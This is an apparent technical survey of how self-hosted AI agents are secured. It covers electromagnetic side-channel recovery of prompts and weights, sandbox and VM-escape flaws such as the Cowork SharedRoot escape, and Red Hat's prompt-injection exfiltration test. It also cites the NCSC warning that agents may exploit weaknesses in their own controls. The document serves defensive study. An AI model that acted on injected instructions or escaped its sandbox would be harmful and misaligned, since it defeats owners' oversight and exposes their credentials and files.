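A list of 50 words covers little of what a model can write. The program that chose among them had no "none of these" option, so it would have labelled every word in a long reply as one of the 50. Its confidence was lower for most ordinary words but often very high for medical words it had not been trained on. An attacker could therefore learn that a conversation was about health but misidentify the illness.

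Estimating h should work better, because the scores cover every token. The researchers tested this with 25 words left out of training. The model behind the 94.3% result placed the correct token in its top 100 in only 11.8% of these cases. The researchers then retrained it to focus on what makes h differ from word to word and to compare its guesses with the whole vocabulary. This raised the share to 67%, with a median rank of 54, but the correct token was in the top five in 0.0% of cases. Another version placed the correct token in the top five in 7.3% of cases, but in the top 100 in only 28.2%.

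The median rank of 54 is close to the number of training words, 50, so it may be partly an effect of the training. The program may have ranked the training words first, followed by similar words. Some of the 67% would then reflect the resemblance between the new words and the training words, not information from the signal. The paper includes no comparison that would settle this, such as a ranking made without the signal. Even so, a rough guess can reveal a topic. For the unseen word "clinic", one version suggested "doctor" and "patient".

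This weakness gives an agent's passwords and access tokens some protection. Suppose an agent writes a random key of ten tokens, none of which the attacker has trained on. If each token independently had a 67% chance of being in the attacker's top 100 guesses, all ten would be among them only 1.8% of the time, and the attacker would still have 100^10 combinations to try. But Adiletta and Sunar found in their cache attack that keys use a fairly small set of tokens. An attacker could therefore train on those tokens in advance, though no one seems to have tested this with electromagnetic signals.

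### Recovering the prompt

Because h depends on all the text so far, it also contains information about the user's prompt. Alhalawani and colleagues ran about 2.6 million prompts through the public model and trained another program to reconstruct the prompt from h. Neither step required physical measurements. They then gave the program values of h they had estimated from the Raspberry Pi's signal. In 88.7% of 1,024 tests, the reconstructed prompt contained the keyword.

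In one case, the user's prompt told the model to say only the words "hello pregnancy", and the program reconstructed it as "Please echo back the phrase 'hello pregnancy' verbatim." The program got the meaning right without ever having seen the original wording. Its mistakes included shortening "influenza" to "influen" and replacing "sadness" with "sleep".

The test was easier than real use because the keyword in the prompt was also the token that the model was about to write. The program could therefore succeed by working out the reply and adding a typical request around it. If someone asks whether a lump might be cancer and the model advises them to see a doctor, the private word, "cancer", appears only in the question, and the tests do not show whether the attack could recover it.

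### From the laboratory to a home

The conditions in the tests were much more favourable than an attacker would usually find:

| In the tests | On a victim's device | The researchers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| The probe was under the board, directly below the processor | A case or a wall mount may be in the way | People often put such devices in accessible places |
| The processor ran at a fixed 1,500 MHz | The speed changes with the workload | More specialised measuring equipment |
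| The board sent a signal when the last step began | The attacker has to find this moment in the recording | Software that recognises the repeating pattern of each token |
| Prompts followed one template, and replies were two tokens long | Prompts and replies vary | The word affects h more than the template does |
| Training and test data came from the same set of recordings | The attacker measures a different board on a different day | Training data from several sessions and conditions |

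The answer about timing is the most convincing, because the recordings show a repeating block for each token, with the model's 16 layers visible within a block. Changes in clock speed could be harder to deal with, since a Raspberry Pi 5 can run at up to 2,400 MHz.

To support their answer about templates, the researchers compared h for the 50 words in 17 templates, using a similarity score where 1 means two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The same word in different templates scored 0.82 on average, while different words in the same template scored 0.71, so the word affects h only slightly more than the template does. The accuracy figures for known words also come from a single template, with the keyword always in the same place. An agent's context may contain thousands of tokens of files and web pages, which could change h in ways the attack program has not encountered.

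An attacker who can place a probe under the board can often take its storage card too, which is quicker and may reveal much more. Measuring the signal makes more sense if the card is encrypted, or if the attacker wants to follow private conversations for weeks without changing anything on the device.

### Whether an attack carries over to another board

In a profiling attack, what the attacker learns from their own board must also hold for the victim's, but Alhalawani and colleagues report no test on a second Raspberry Pi. An earlier attack called ScaAR provides some evidence about a smaller change than switching boards. Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel*, used it to identify the category of image a neural network was processing, such as a dog or a ship. They argue that an attacker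 often doesn't need the exact input, because the category alone may be private.

ScaAR, trained on recordings from an FPGA (a chip whose circuits a developer can reconfigure), identified the class of a picture with 84.4% accuracy. It was still 80.0% accurate on new recordings made after the measuring equipment was set up again. A profiling attack can therefore still work after a small change in the probe's position, at least on the same board.

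ScaAR needed only one recording per picture and no knowledge of the network's weights. Its accuracy on the FPGA ranged from 45.6% to 92.8% depending on the network and set of pictures, compared with about 10% for guessing. On a Raspberry Pi 3 slowed to 600 MHz, it reached 96.3%. This is surprisingly high, since the type of network under attack classified only 72.4% of such pictures correctly. The result is possible because the signal depends on the picture as well as on the network's answer, but it would be more convincing if another team repeated it. The attack failed on an untrained network, which suggests that the signal came from the network's calculations and not from the transfer of the picture to the chip.

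Bigger differences between devices can defeat an attack. In *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026) built the same network in four different ways on one FPGA board. Attack programs trained on one design mostly did no better than chance on the others, and the best result was about 15%. Two Raspberry Pis of the same model differ far less than those designs, but a different version of the software that runs the AI model, or a differently compressed copy of the AI model, might still hinder an attack. An attacker would therefore need to know what the victim has installed.

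### Stealing weights and measuring from a distance

Most people who run an agent at home use a public model, so its weights are not secret. A company that puts its own model in a camera or a drone loses more if someone steals the weights. The BarraCUDA attack recovers weights from Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers with a graphics processor. Horvath and colleagues removed the heatsinks, cooled the boards with a fan and placed a probe between components of the power supply.

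The researchers recovered 9,564 weights and related values from the first two layers of an image-recognition network on the Jetson Nano. Recording took ten days, aligning the recordings took another one or two, and recovering each weight then took about six minutes. At that rate, a million weights would take one computer about 11 years, although an attacker could divide the work among many computers. The network has millions of weights, and the researchers did not have the resources to recover them all, but they think a state or a wealthy company could. They also recovered 316 weights on the newer Jetson Orin Nano. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to follow its guidelines on preventing physical access.

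Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) made the attack more efficient in *Kraken* by combining evidence from the many calculations in which a network uses each weight. On the Orin Nano, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small test network. When they combined three sets of these calculations, they identified one weight after about 10,000 recordings, whereas BarraCUDA had needed up to 20 million on the older Nano. They had to choose the network's inputs, which makes the method harder to use on a language model.

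*Kraken* also includes measurements from a distance. Horvath and colleagues ran LLaMA 3.2 1B on an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card and recorded its emissions with an antenna and a radio receiver. The signal clearly showed how many tokens the model had generated, and it also varied with the input. The researchers then tried to recover three weights from one metre away, through glass, using two million recordings and assuming they already knew the seven weights before each one. Among 5,106 candidates, the correct values ranked first, fifth and twelfth. They describe exploiting this signal as "not yet practical".

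| Attack | Device | Position of the probe or antenna | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | Under the board | Known words, and rough guesses at others |
| ScaAR | FPGA board and Raspberry Pi 3 | On the board | The class of a picture |
| ScaAR, pilot test | Raspberry Pi 5 at 300 MHz | On the board | The length of a reply, and a difference between two tokens |
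| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano and Orin Nano | On the board, with the heatsink removed | 9,564 and 316 weights and related values |
| Kraken | Jetson Orin Nano | On the chip | 288 weights |
| Kraken | RTX 4090 graphics card | 25 cm and 1 m away | The length of a reply, and close guesses at single weights |

None of these attacks recovered words from a distance, so a neighbour with an antenna is a much less realistic threat today than a visitor who can handle the device. The length of a reply reveals little on its own, although it could show when somebody is using the agent.

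Moving the model to a dedicated AI chip may not stop the leak. *Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues) presents an electromagnetic attack on the inputs of Google's Coral Edge TPU, a low-power chip for running neural networks. However, *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues) found that attacks of this kind depend heavily on the hardware, so an attacker would have to start again for each type of chip.

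### Shielding, random order and masking

A metal shield weakens the electromagnetic field outside it. According to Horvath and colleagues, shielding would prevent attacks from a distance without any changes to the software, but they did not test it. A shield protects less well against someone with physical access to the device, who may be able to open it. The owner would also have to leave openings for cables and keep the processor cool, and a closed metal case can block the board's Wi-Fi.

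Randomised execution order makes it harder for an attacker to know which part of a recording corresponds to which weight. A model can calculate its token scores, or add up the parts of each score, in any order and get essentially the same result. If the order changes every time, the signal from each weight moves between recordings.

In *PermuteV*, Narkthong and Xu (2025) modified a simple processor core to shuffle the repetitions of a loop in small blocks, and tested it on the multiply-and-add operation that neural networks use. They report that blocks of four to eight repetitions were enough to defend against the electromagnetic attack, with very little loss of speed. An earlier design that shuffled individual instructions slowed programs by 13.7% to 41.8%. The owner of a Raspberry Pi can't add either design to its processor but could benefit from shuffling in software. *Make Shuffling Great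 Again* (2025) proposes such a method for neural networks and tests it against correlation analysis.

Shuffling usually makes an attacker collect more recordings rather than preventing the attack. An attacker can record a model many times to extract its weights, but may get only one recording of a private reply. Shuffling may therefore protect text better than weights. Profiling attacks could reduce this advantage by learning patterns that don't depend on exact timing. ScaAR, for example, kept most of its accuracy when the researchers shifted the recordings by random amounts.

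Masking hides a secret number by splitting it into parts that look random. For the last step of a language model, the software could choose a random list of numbers, r, and calculate the scores in two parts:

W(h − r) + Wr = Wh

In the earlier example, h was (2, 1). If r is (5, −3), then h − r is (−3, 4). The score for "cancer" is −9 from h − r and 15 from r, which add up to the correct 6. If r is new each time, neither part alone reliably reveals h.

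Masking, which splits each secret value into two randomized parts, would roughly double the work in the model's last step. The rest of the model would also need protection, because its other layers process the same text. Narkthong and Xu cite a fully masked network on an FPGA that was only 3.5% slower but needed 5.9 times as much chip area. A Raspberry Pi has no spare chip area, so masking on it would have to take extra time instead. Attackers can also combine the signals from both parts, which *Kraken* describes as a well-known way to defeat masking.

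Liu and colleagues found that spreading a neural network's calculations over more clock cycles reduced their attack's accuracy from 50.2% to 26.6%, still above the roughly 10% expected from guessing. It also made the network 13 times slower, cutting its speed from 3,144 images per second to 241. Few owners would accept that slowdown in a language model.

Alhalawani and colleagues recommend shielding, randomizing the order of operations, and masking for language models, but did not test any of them. Trusted execution environments do not remove the signal, because the processor still computes on unencrypted data. For now, the most dependable protection for an agent on a small board is to keep the board out of strangers' reach.

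## User-space kernels and virtual machines as stronger boundaries

Restricting access to a board does not protect it from hostile code already running on it. In an ordinary container, such code can call the host's kernel directly. User-space kernels and virtual machines prevent this. gVisor, an open-source user-space kernel from Google, imitates a Linux kernel and answers most system calls itself. A virtual machine runs a real kernel of its own, separate from the host's.

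Amazon developed Firecracker for its cloud services to run microVMs, virtual machines stripped down to start fast and use little memory. Kata Containers is a container runtime that starts containers inside a virtual machine, so developers can keep using their existing container images. It can run the virtual machine with Firecracker or a larger program.

Anthropic uses different boundaries for different products. Willison (2026), summarising the company's own account, reports that Claude.ai runs code under gVisor, while Claude Code on a user's computer relies on a lighter sandbox. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, has a local mode that uses a virtual machine.

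### Reading one file

Suppose an agent needs to read an invoice in its workspace folder. In a plain container, the process requests the file from the host's kernel, as any other program would, and the kernel reads it from the disk.

The process makes the same request, but gVisor intercepts it and passes it to a program called the Sentry. The Sentry has its own file system code, process list and network code. It checks whether the process may read the invoice and then gets the data from the host, sometimes through a helper process. The host's kernel still reads the disk, but it receives requests only from the Sentry and the helper. A strict seccomp filter limits the Sentry to a short list of system calls, so an attacker who takes over the Sentry has few rights and still needs a second flaw to control the host.

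In a Firecracker microVM, the request goes to the guest kernel, which looks for the invoice on a virtual disk stored as one large file on the host. Firecracker, an ordinary process on the host, reads the right part of that file and puts the data into the guest's memory. The host's kernel receives a request to read part of the file, but the request doesn't identify the document the agent wanted. The hypervisor, KVM, is part of the host's kernel and uses the processor's virtualisation features to isolate the guest. A separate program called the jailer can start Firecracker with few rights, in case an attacker takes it over.

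Kata also sends the request to a guest kernel, but it often shares a folder instead of a disk. The guest kernel relies on virtiofsd, a service on the host, to open the invoice and return its contents. Sharing a folder is convenient because changes appear on both sides at once, but virtiofsd has to interpret file names and links from a guest that may be hostile.

| | What answers the agent's system calls | What gets the file from the host | What an attacker has to get through |
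|---|---|---|---|
| Plain container | Host kernel | Host kernel | Host kernel |
| gVisor | Sentry | Sentry or its helper | Sentry, then its filter and the host kernel |
| Firecracker | Guest kernel | Firecracker | Guest kernel, then KVM, Firecracker or the host's network code |
| Kata with a shared folder | Guest kernel | virtiofsd | Guest kernel, then the hypervisor, virtiofsd or the host's network code |

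### The cost of an extra kernel

gVisor doesn't start a second operating system, so it adds little to a container's start time and needs extra memory mainly for the Sentry. Calculations run at normal speed, but system calls take longer. Suppose each one takes two extra microseconds. An agent that makes 10,000 calls while sorting invoices loses 20 milliseconds, which nobody will notice next to the seconds it spends waiting for the model. A large software build that makes 10 million calls loses 20 seconds. Opening files can cost more than the average call, so jobs with thousands of small files suffer most. Some programs also fail because gVisor doesn't imitate every part of Linux.

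In a virtual machine, by contrast, most system calls stay inside the guest and run at nearly full speed, but the guest takes time to start and needs its own memory. Firecracker's specification allows up to 125 milliseconds from the start command to the guest's first program, and up to 5 megabytes for the Firecracker process. Those limits apply to a minimal guest on a server and exclude the agent's startup time and the guest's own memory, which is nearly all the memory used. Kata usually needs more time and memory than Firecracker alone, because it adds management software and often uses a larger virtual machine program.

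Start time matters to a service such as Vercel's, which continually creates new virtual machines to run AI-written code. A household assistant starts once and stays on, so its owner is more likely to run short of memory than to be bothered by a slow start.

### What a small device can run

A virtual machine of this kind needs a processor with virtualisation features and an operating system that lets the owner use them, but gVisor can work without those features. All three tools have versions for 64-bit Arm processors, the kind in recent Raspberry Pis, but a board maker's changes to the kernel can still stop a tool from working.

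| Device | Virtual machine | gVisor |
|---|---|---|
| Recent laptop or mini PC | Yes | On Linux, or inside a Linux virtual machine |
| Raspberry Pi 4 or 5 | With a 64-bit system and enough memory | If it works with the board's kernel |
| $10 board | Usually not | Usually not |
| Old Android phone | Usually not, because the owner can't use the virtualisation features | Usually not |
| Cheap rented server | Only if the provider allows a virtual machine inside another | Usually |

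The amount of memory a guest needs depends heavily on the agent. On a Raspberry Pi with 2 gigabytes of memory, a guest for OpenClaw would use more than half of it. PicoClaw would fit in a guest with 128 megabytes, most of which would go to the guest kernel and its cached files.

Running the model on the board adds to the problem. If the model runs inside the guest, the guest needs enough memory for all of its weights. The owner can instead keep the model on the host and let the agent reach it over a local connection. This saves memory but gives hostile code in the guest a host service to attack.

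### PwnEscape

In October 2026, Paulos Yibelo of pwn.ai showed that code in a Firecracker microVM could take over the host. Yibelo found the flaw, PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), during a $1 million challenge to break Vercel's sandbox. According to the technology news site iTnews, the flaw is in the host kernel's networking code, which processes the packets that a virtual machine sends, rather than in Firecracker or KVM.

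A packet carries a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damage. To save work, a virtual machine can leave the checksum for the host to calculate and tell the host where to write it. The host's kernel checked the packet's header before writing the checksum, but didn't make sure that the checksum would land outside the header. A hostile virtual machine could therefore make the kernel overwrite the header's recorded length. In the demonstration, the kernel then copied 60 bytes from a packet that held only 28, so the outgoing traffic included 32 bytes of neighbouring host memory.

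The researchers read the host's memory, and Cybernews reports that they also managed some writes to the kernel's memory. A later exploit used both abilities to make Firecracker run a function of the attacker's choice as root. The researchers had this function print a message instead of doing damage.

Yibelo ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer, which production systems are not supposed to do. The jailer would have limited what an attacker could do through the Firecracker process. It may not be a complete defense, though, because the kernel enforces the jailer's limits and this attack could already change parts of the kernel's memory. AWS said that EC2, Lambda and Fargate were unaffected and that their customers did not need to do anything.

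People who run their own virtual machines have to update the host's kernel and restart, since no change inside the guest can fix the flaw. AWS lists kernel versions from 4.4, released in 2016, to 6.18 as affected. The fix entered the main kernel on 14 October. Debian and Amazon Linux had released fixed versions by the end of the month, while Ubuntu and SUSE were still working on theirs. Moving an agent into a virtual machine reduces the number of host flaws that its code can reach, but the host still needs regular updates. A guest with no network connection would not offer this route.

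Yibelo's team spent less than $700 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used for most of the reasoning in developing the attack. Adel Ka, who leads a security team at Perplexity AI, rediscovered the flaw with an AI assistant in under two hours, after seeing a screenshot of the bounty and giving the assistant a one-word hint. Cybernews knew of no confirmed attack on a real system.

### Flaws in the hypervisor

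Other flaws in 2026 were in the software that runs the virtual machines. Hyunwoo Kim, who found Dirty Frag, also reported ITScape (CVE-2026-46316), a race condition (an error that depends on the timing of two operations). *When the bug is real but the path isn't* (Nanos, 2026) describes ITScape as the first publicly documented guest-to-host escape on the Arm version of KVM. *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)*, an advisory from the server-management software maker VirtFusion, explains that an attacker with root in the guest can corrupt the host's kernel and run code there as root.

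Only some Arm boards are exposed. The faulty code imitates part of an interrupt controller, the circuit that signals a processor when a device needs attention, and only newer controller designs have this part. The Raspberry Pi 4 and 5 use an older design, so ITScape probably doesn't affect them. The Orange Pi 5 uses a newer one and may be vulnerable until its kernel gets the fix.

Kim's Januscape affects KVM on Intel and AMD processors. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026) describes it as a 16-year-old flaw in which the kernel keeps using memory it has already freed. Hosts are at risk if they accept untrusted guests and let them run their own virtual machines. An owner who rents a server with that feature to isolate an agent better may therefore be on a host that other customers could attack through this flaw, unless the provider has updated it.

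Firecracker had a flaw, CVE-2026-5747, on both x86 and Arm processors. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, traces it to an out-of-bounds write. A guest with root access could change a virtual device's settings after starting it, making Firecracker write to the wrong memory, which could crash it. Running code on the host required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix the flaw.

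Exploiting ITScape or the Firecracker flaw requires root inside the guest. An owner can make root harder to get by running the agent under an ordinary account in the guest and updating the guest's kernel as well as the host's. Nagashima's design gives agents full administrator rights in the guest, which is convenient but removes this protection. Nanos uses ITScape to argue for minimal runtimes, since an attacker can't exploit a feature the virtual machine doesn't have.

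### When the guest can reach the host's files

Agents are most useful when they can work on the owner's files, but the software that shares those files can undo a virtual machine's protection. *CVE-2026-47243* (Bombo, 2026) describes such a flaw in Kata. One configuration ran virtiofsd, the file-sharing daemon, as root and without a sandbox, and an attacker with root in the guest could send requests straight to it.

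virtiofsd should have kept every request inside the shared folder. But when a guest asked it to create a file link, it accepted a full path to somewhere else on the host. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47243*, an attacker could use this to place a link among the host's scheduled tasks, and the host would then run the attacker's commands as root. Version 3.31.0 of Kata fixed the flaw. It also fixed CVE-2026-44210, in which Kata did not properly separate a command's options from untrusted data. That flaw let an attacker read or write any file on the host, according to the vulnerability database GCVE.

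The path error in virtiofsd resembles those in OpenClaw's sandbox checks and in runc, but the consequence was worse because virtiofsd had unrestricted root privileges. If virtiofsd had run under an ordinary account that could open only the shared folder, the same error would have given an attacker much less access.

Claude Cowork's virtual machine failed as a boundary on Macs without any such error in the file-sharing software. Cowork's desktop app runs under the user's macOS account, while the agent's commands run in a Linux guest. Each session gets its own temporary guest account with few rights, and a seccomp filter limits its system calls. Users choose which folders to connect, so they could reasonably expect the agent to reach only those.

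*Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw that researchers at Accomplish AI named SharedRoot. Cowork gave its virtual machine read and write access to the Mac's entire file system. It hid the shared file system from the session's account but not from the VM's root account. Anyone who became root in the VM could therefore open the user's files on the Mac, including login keys and cloud credentials, with the user's own rights.

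The researchers became root through CVE-2026-46331, a flaw in the guest kernel's code for editing network packets. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains that the kernel mishandled copies of data and could write into the page cache, as in Copy Fail. Ordinary users normally can't reach this code, but Cowork's guest let them create user namespaces, which gave them the necessary network rights. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI described connecting one folder and sending a short message, after which the agent read and wrote files all over the Mac without a permission prompt.

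The shared disk made the guest's root account as powerful as the Mac user, so the security of the user's files depended on an ordinary Linux kernel, much as it would in a container. The hypervisor worked as intended, and the attacker did not break out of the guest's memory, take over the Mac's kernel or become root on the Mac.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem, but anyone who runs it locally is still exposed. Accomplish AI estimated that the flaw had affected about 500,000 Mac users.

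Yomtov argues that patching this one kernel flaw is not enough, because others regularly appear in the same part of Linux and a guest will always lack some of the fixes. The argument is convincing as a criticism of Cowork's design but less so as a general claim that faster patching doesn't matter, since every kernel fix closes one way to become root. Accomplish AI recommends turning off user namespaces for ordinary accounts, tightening the system-call filter and stopping the guest from loading kernel modules on demand. Its most useful recommendation is to share only the folders the user connected, because even a complete takeover of the guest would then expose only those folders.

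SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Armadin described two other weaknesses in Cowork for Windows. A program already running on the PC could run commands as root in the virtual machine and replace Cowork's egress allowlist with one that permitted every site. Anthropic does not consider this a security issue, because the attacker must first be able to run code on the host.

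The attack goes from the host into the guest, so Anthropic is right that it is not an escape from the virtual machine. But security software on a PC may be unable to monitor much of what happens inside a virtual machine, so malware could still use Cowork's guest to send out stolen data with less risk of detection.

### Red Hat's test of a virtual machine and a network filter

A virtual machine also doesn't control what an agent sends to the internet. In July 2026, Red Hat tested this with two attacks on OpenCode, a coding agent that used the model Gemma 4 31B. Red Hat sells the Kata-based product in the test and OpenShift, its commercial version of Kubernetes, so it had a reason to want a good result. It also published the scripts and settings, which lets others repeat the test.

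Red Hat ran the same agent in three setups. The first used a Kata virtual machine without a network filter. The second used an ordinary runc container with OpenShell, a sandbox from Nvidia that combines Landlock, seccomp and a network proxy. The proxy allowed connections only to the server that ran the model. The third ran OpenShell inside the Kata virtual machine.

For the first attack, Red Hat hid instructions in the description of a harmless-looking code change, telling the agent to read its environment variables and send them to a supposed compliance dashboard. The testers ran the command themselves in each set-up rather than waiting for the model to obey, so the results show how well the sandboxes contained a successful prompt injection, but not how often one would succeed.

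The second attack used Copy Fail to change the cached copy of a harmless marker file. The testers then started a new container from the same image on the same machine and checked whether the altered file appeared there. They cleared the host's page cache between tests.

| Set-up | Sending secrets out | Changing another container's file |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine only | Succeeded | Failed |
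| OpenShell only | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Both | Blocked | Failed |

Red Hat labels the one successful Copy Fail attack "host compromised", which overstates the result. The attack changed a file that another container used, but the testers did not gain root on the host. The breach is still serious, and an attacker might be able to turn it into control of the host.

The virtual machine also passed only a limited test. The exploit could not alter even the guest's own copy of its container's files, because the guest reads them through virtio-fs, the file-sharing method that virtiofsd provides. The test therefore did not examine what happens after an attacker takes over the guest's kernel, the starting point for the failures in Kata and Cowork.

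Red Hat also argues that a system-call filter could not have stopped Copy Fail without breaking programs that need the kernel's encryption functions. That is too pessimistic, because Docker's newer default filter already blocks one route to those functions. An ordinary container with an up-to-date filter might have passed this test.

Even so, the main conclusion follows from how the two layers work. The virtual machine had no list of permitted destinations, and OpenShell's protections all depended on the kernel that Copy Fail attacked. Owners can also combine the two layers with other products, such as Vercel Sandbox, which puts a microVM behind a network filter. AIR's attack through an approved server would still get past both.

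### Advice from the NCSC

The UK's NCSC published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The agency is working on formal guidance to replace it. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the NCSC wants agents to always run in a sandbox, with several layers of isolation and regular configuration checks. The agency warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in these controls.

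The NCSC provides a scale for how well an agent's computing is isolated, from an agent that runs alongside other work with no isolation to one that has dedicated hardware. A similar scale for networks runs from unrestricted access to no external connection, with the model hosted locally. For especially risky work, the agency recommends a disconnected environment with the necessary tools and information downloaded beforehand.

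NVIDIA recommends separating the sandbox's kernel from the host's with a microVM, a Kata container or a full virtual machine. This is a sensible starting point for an agent that reads strangers' messages, especially if its owner installs updates slowly. PwnEscape doesn't justify going back to plain containers, because code in a container already shares the host's kernel and can attack much more of it.

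An owner who assumes a virtual machine is enough could end up with something like Cowork's arrangement, in which the agent had its own kernel but could still access every file the user could open. The NCSC's advice to check configurations addresses this more directly than a rule about hypervisors would, because someone checking the list of shared folders could have spotted the problem without knowing about any kernel flaw.

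The NCSC wrote mainly for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents, although Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, considers its thinking useful to any business. Some of the NCSC's advice may be easier to follow at home. Giving each agent its own computer would be expensive for a company with hundreds of them, but a household needs only one spare board, which can run the agent without a hypervisor. The owner still has to limit what that board can reach over the home network.

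## Hardware-protected execution on edge devices

Running an agent on a separate board or in a virtual machine protects the owner's other files, but leaves the agent exposed to the machine it runs on. The host's kernel can read all of an ordinary virtual machine's memory, so malware that takes over the host can copy the agent's prompts and access tokens. If the model runs locally, the malware can also copy or change its weights. *AgenTEE* cites research in which removing a single critical weight badly damaged a model, so even a free public model needs protection against tampering.

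The processor shields the memory and execution of a trusted execution environment (TEE) from the operating system. *Bringing Confidential Computing to Android* (Kuhne, Sridhara et al., 2026) also requires that software outside the TEE be able to confirm what is running inside it.

Attestation lets someone check what software a trusted execution environment (TEE) has loaded before sending it a password. When the TEE starts, trusted firmware calculates a hash of the software, which is a short code that changes if any part of the software changes. The device then signs a report containing the hash and a fresh random number, which prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. It signs with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The sender checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one before sending the password. Attestation doesn't show whether the software has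 flaws or whether an attacker has taken it over since it loaded.

The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for the protection to hold. For an ordinary virtual machine, it includes the hypervisor, which AgenTEE puts at about 300,000 lines of code. The newest Arm design replaces the hypervisor in this role with firmware of about 27,000 lines, which leaves fewer places for a serious flaw.

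### TrustZone, protected virtual machines and CCA

Arm introduced TrustZone in 2004, according to *CCX* (2026). It divides the processor into a normal world, which runs the main operating system, and a secure world that the normal world can't read. *Confidential Computing on Arm* (Mordaunt, 2026) describes the secure world as a single fixed area that usually belongs to the device's maker. The secure world suits small services such as copy protection for films, but the device's owner normally can't install an agent there.

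Language models are also hard to run in TrustZone because it protects only a few large, unbroken blocks of memory. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) runs Llama 3 8B in the secure world of an Orange Pi board. With a simple design, preparing the model took 11.6 seconds, and reading a 512-token prompt then took 164 seconds because the secure world could use only the main processor. *TZ-LLM* reduces these delays by loading the model in parts while it is already working and by letting the secure world use the board's AI chip. Compared with an unprotected model, the first token then took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average, and later tokens came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. The design protects a company's model from the device's owner, but it excludes physical attacks on memory because TrustZone doesn't require memory encryption.

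Android's protected virtual machines are more flexible. A hypervisor called pKVM, based on Linux's KVM, stops Android's own kernel from reading a protected machine's memory. Kuhne and colleagues argue that this arrangement is still not a TEE. The hypervisor alone keeps the machines apart and has access to all of them, so one flaw in it could expose them all. Even if the phone encrypts its memory, Android and the protected machines use the same key.

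Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* reports that an outside laboratory certified pKVM as resistant to skilled and well-funded attackers, while many TEEs have a lower certification or none. The certificate is good evidence that flaws in pKVM are hard to find, but it doesn't reduce the damage if somebody finds one.

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), introduced in 2021, moves isolation from the hypervisor to the processor and its firmware. It adds a realm world for protected virtual machines, called realms, and a root world for the most privileged firmware. A table records which world each small region of memory belongs to, and only the root world's firmware can change it. If malware in the host's kernel tries to read a region that holds an agent's password, the processor finds that the region belongs to the realm world and blocks the read before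 any data leaves memory. When a realm closes, the firmware overwrites its memory with zeros before returning it to the host (*Sharing is caring*, 2026).

The host still controls when a realm runs and how much memory it gets. Malware that has taken over the host can therefore stop an agent in a realm, even though it can't read the agent's memory.

| | TrustZone | Android protected virtual machine | CCA realm |
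|---|---|---|---|
| What usually runs inside | Small services from the device's maker | A virtual machine that the maker's rules permit | An ordinary virtual machine |
| What keeps the operating system out | Processor and firmware | Hypervisor | Processor and firmware |
| Memory | Usually a fixed amount | Assigned when needed | Assigned when needed |
| Where it is available | Most Arm phones and many boards | Newer Android phones | Some new servers |

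### What is on sale

Protected virtual machines are the most realistic of these options for a phone bought today. Android Authority reports that Google requires new chips launched for Android 15 to support Android's virtualisation framework. The phone's maker can still restrict which protected virtual machines start, so an owner may not be able to run their chosen agent in one.

No CCA chip was available for testing AgenTEE, and as late as November, *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) reported that no commercial processor supported CCA. That already appears outdated for servers. NVIDIA's *Delivering Vera* announces large-scale shipments of the Vera server processor, NVIDIA lists confidential computing among its features, and Ubuntu has a request to add CCA support for it to the kernel. Fujitsu is also developing a server processor with CCA.

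No phone, laptop or small board with working CCA seems to be on sale yet. The Raspberry Pi 5 and Orange Pi 5 use an older generation of Arm cores, so a software update can't add CCA. PCs are no better off, since Intel has discontinued the consumer version of its SGX protection, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). Owners who rent a server may be able to get a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, depending on the provider.

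### AgenTEE

AgenTEE puts each part of an agent in its own realm on a single device, because the companies that supply the parts may not trust one another. One realm holds the agent runtime, another holds the model, and others hold third-party applications such as a travel-booking service.

Each realm starts from a public software image that contains no secrets. It opens an encrypted connection to the company that supplies the part and sends a signed attestation report. The company checks that the realm is running the expected software, then sends the model's weights, the agent's standing instructions or whatever else it wants to protect.

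The realms also check one another's attestation before they communicate. They exchange data through shared memory that the operating system can't access, so they don't need to encrypt every message. The user types a request into an ordinary app, which passes it to the agent's realm.

The tests ran a chatbot and a trip planner, each with two small models, on a Radxa Rock 5B board using OpenCCA, which imitates CCA in software. The table gives the median time, in seconds, to complete one query.

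| Agent and model | Ordinary processes | Ordinary virtual machines | AgenTEE | Slowdown against processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.45 | 96.29 | 98.25 | 5.1% |
| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 277.80 | 284.90 | 289.55 | 4.2% |
| Trip planner, GPT-2 Medium | 163.82 | 168.99 | 170.77 | 4.2% |
| Trip planner, Llama 3.2 1B | 462.31 | 473.26 | 485.18 | 4.9% |

The paper's main result is an overhead of less than 5.15% compared with ordinary processes. (The last row lists 4.08%, but the paper's times work out to 4.9%.) The overhead was less than 2.53% compared with ordinary virtual machines, which means much of the extra time comes from using virtual machines.

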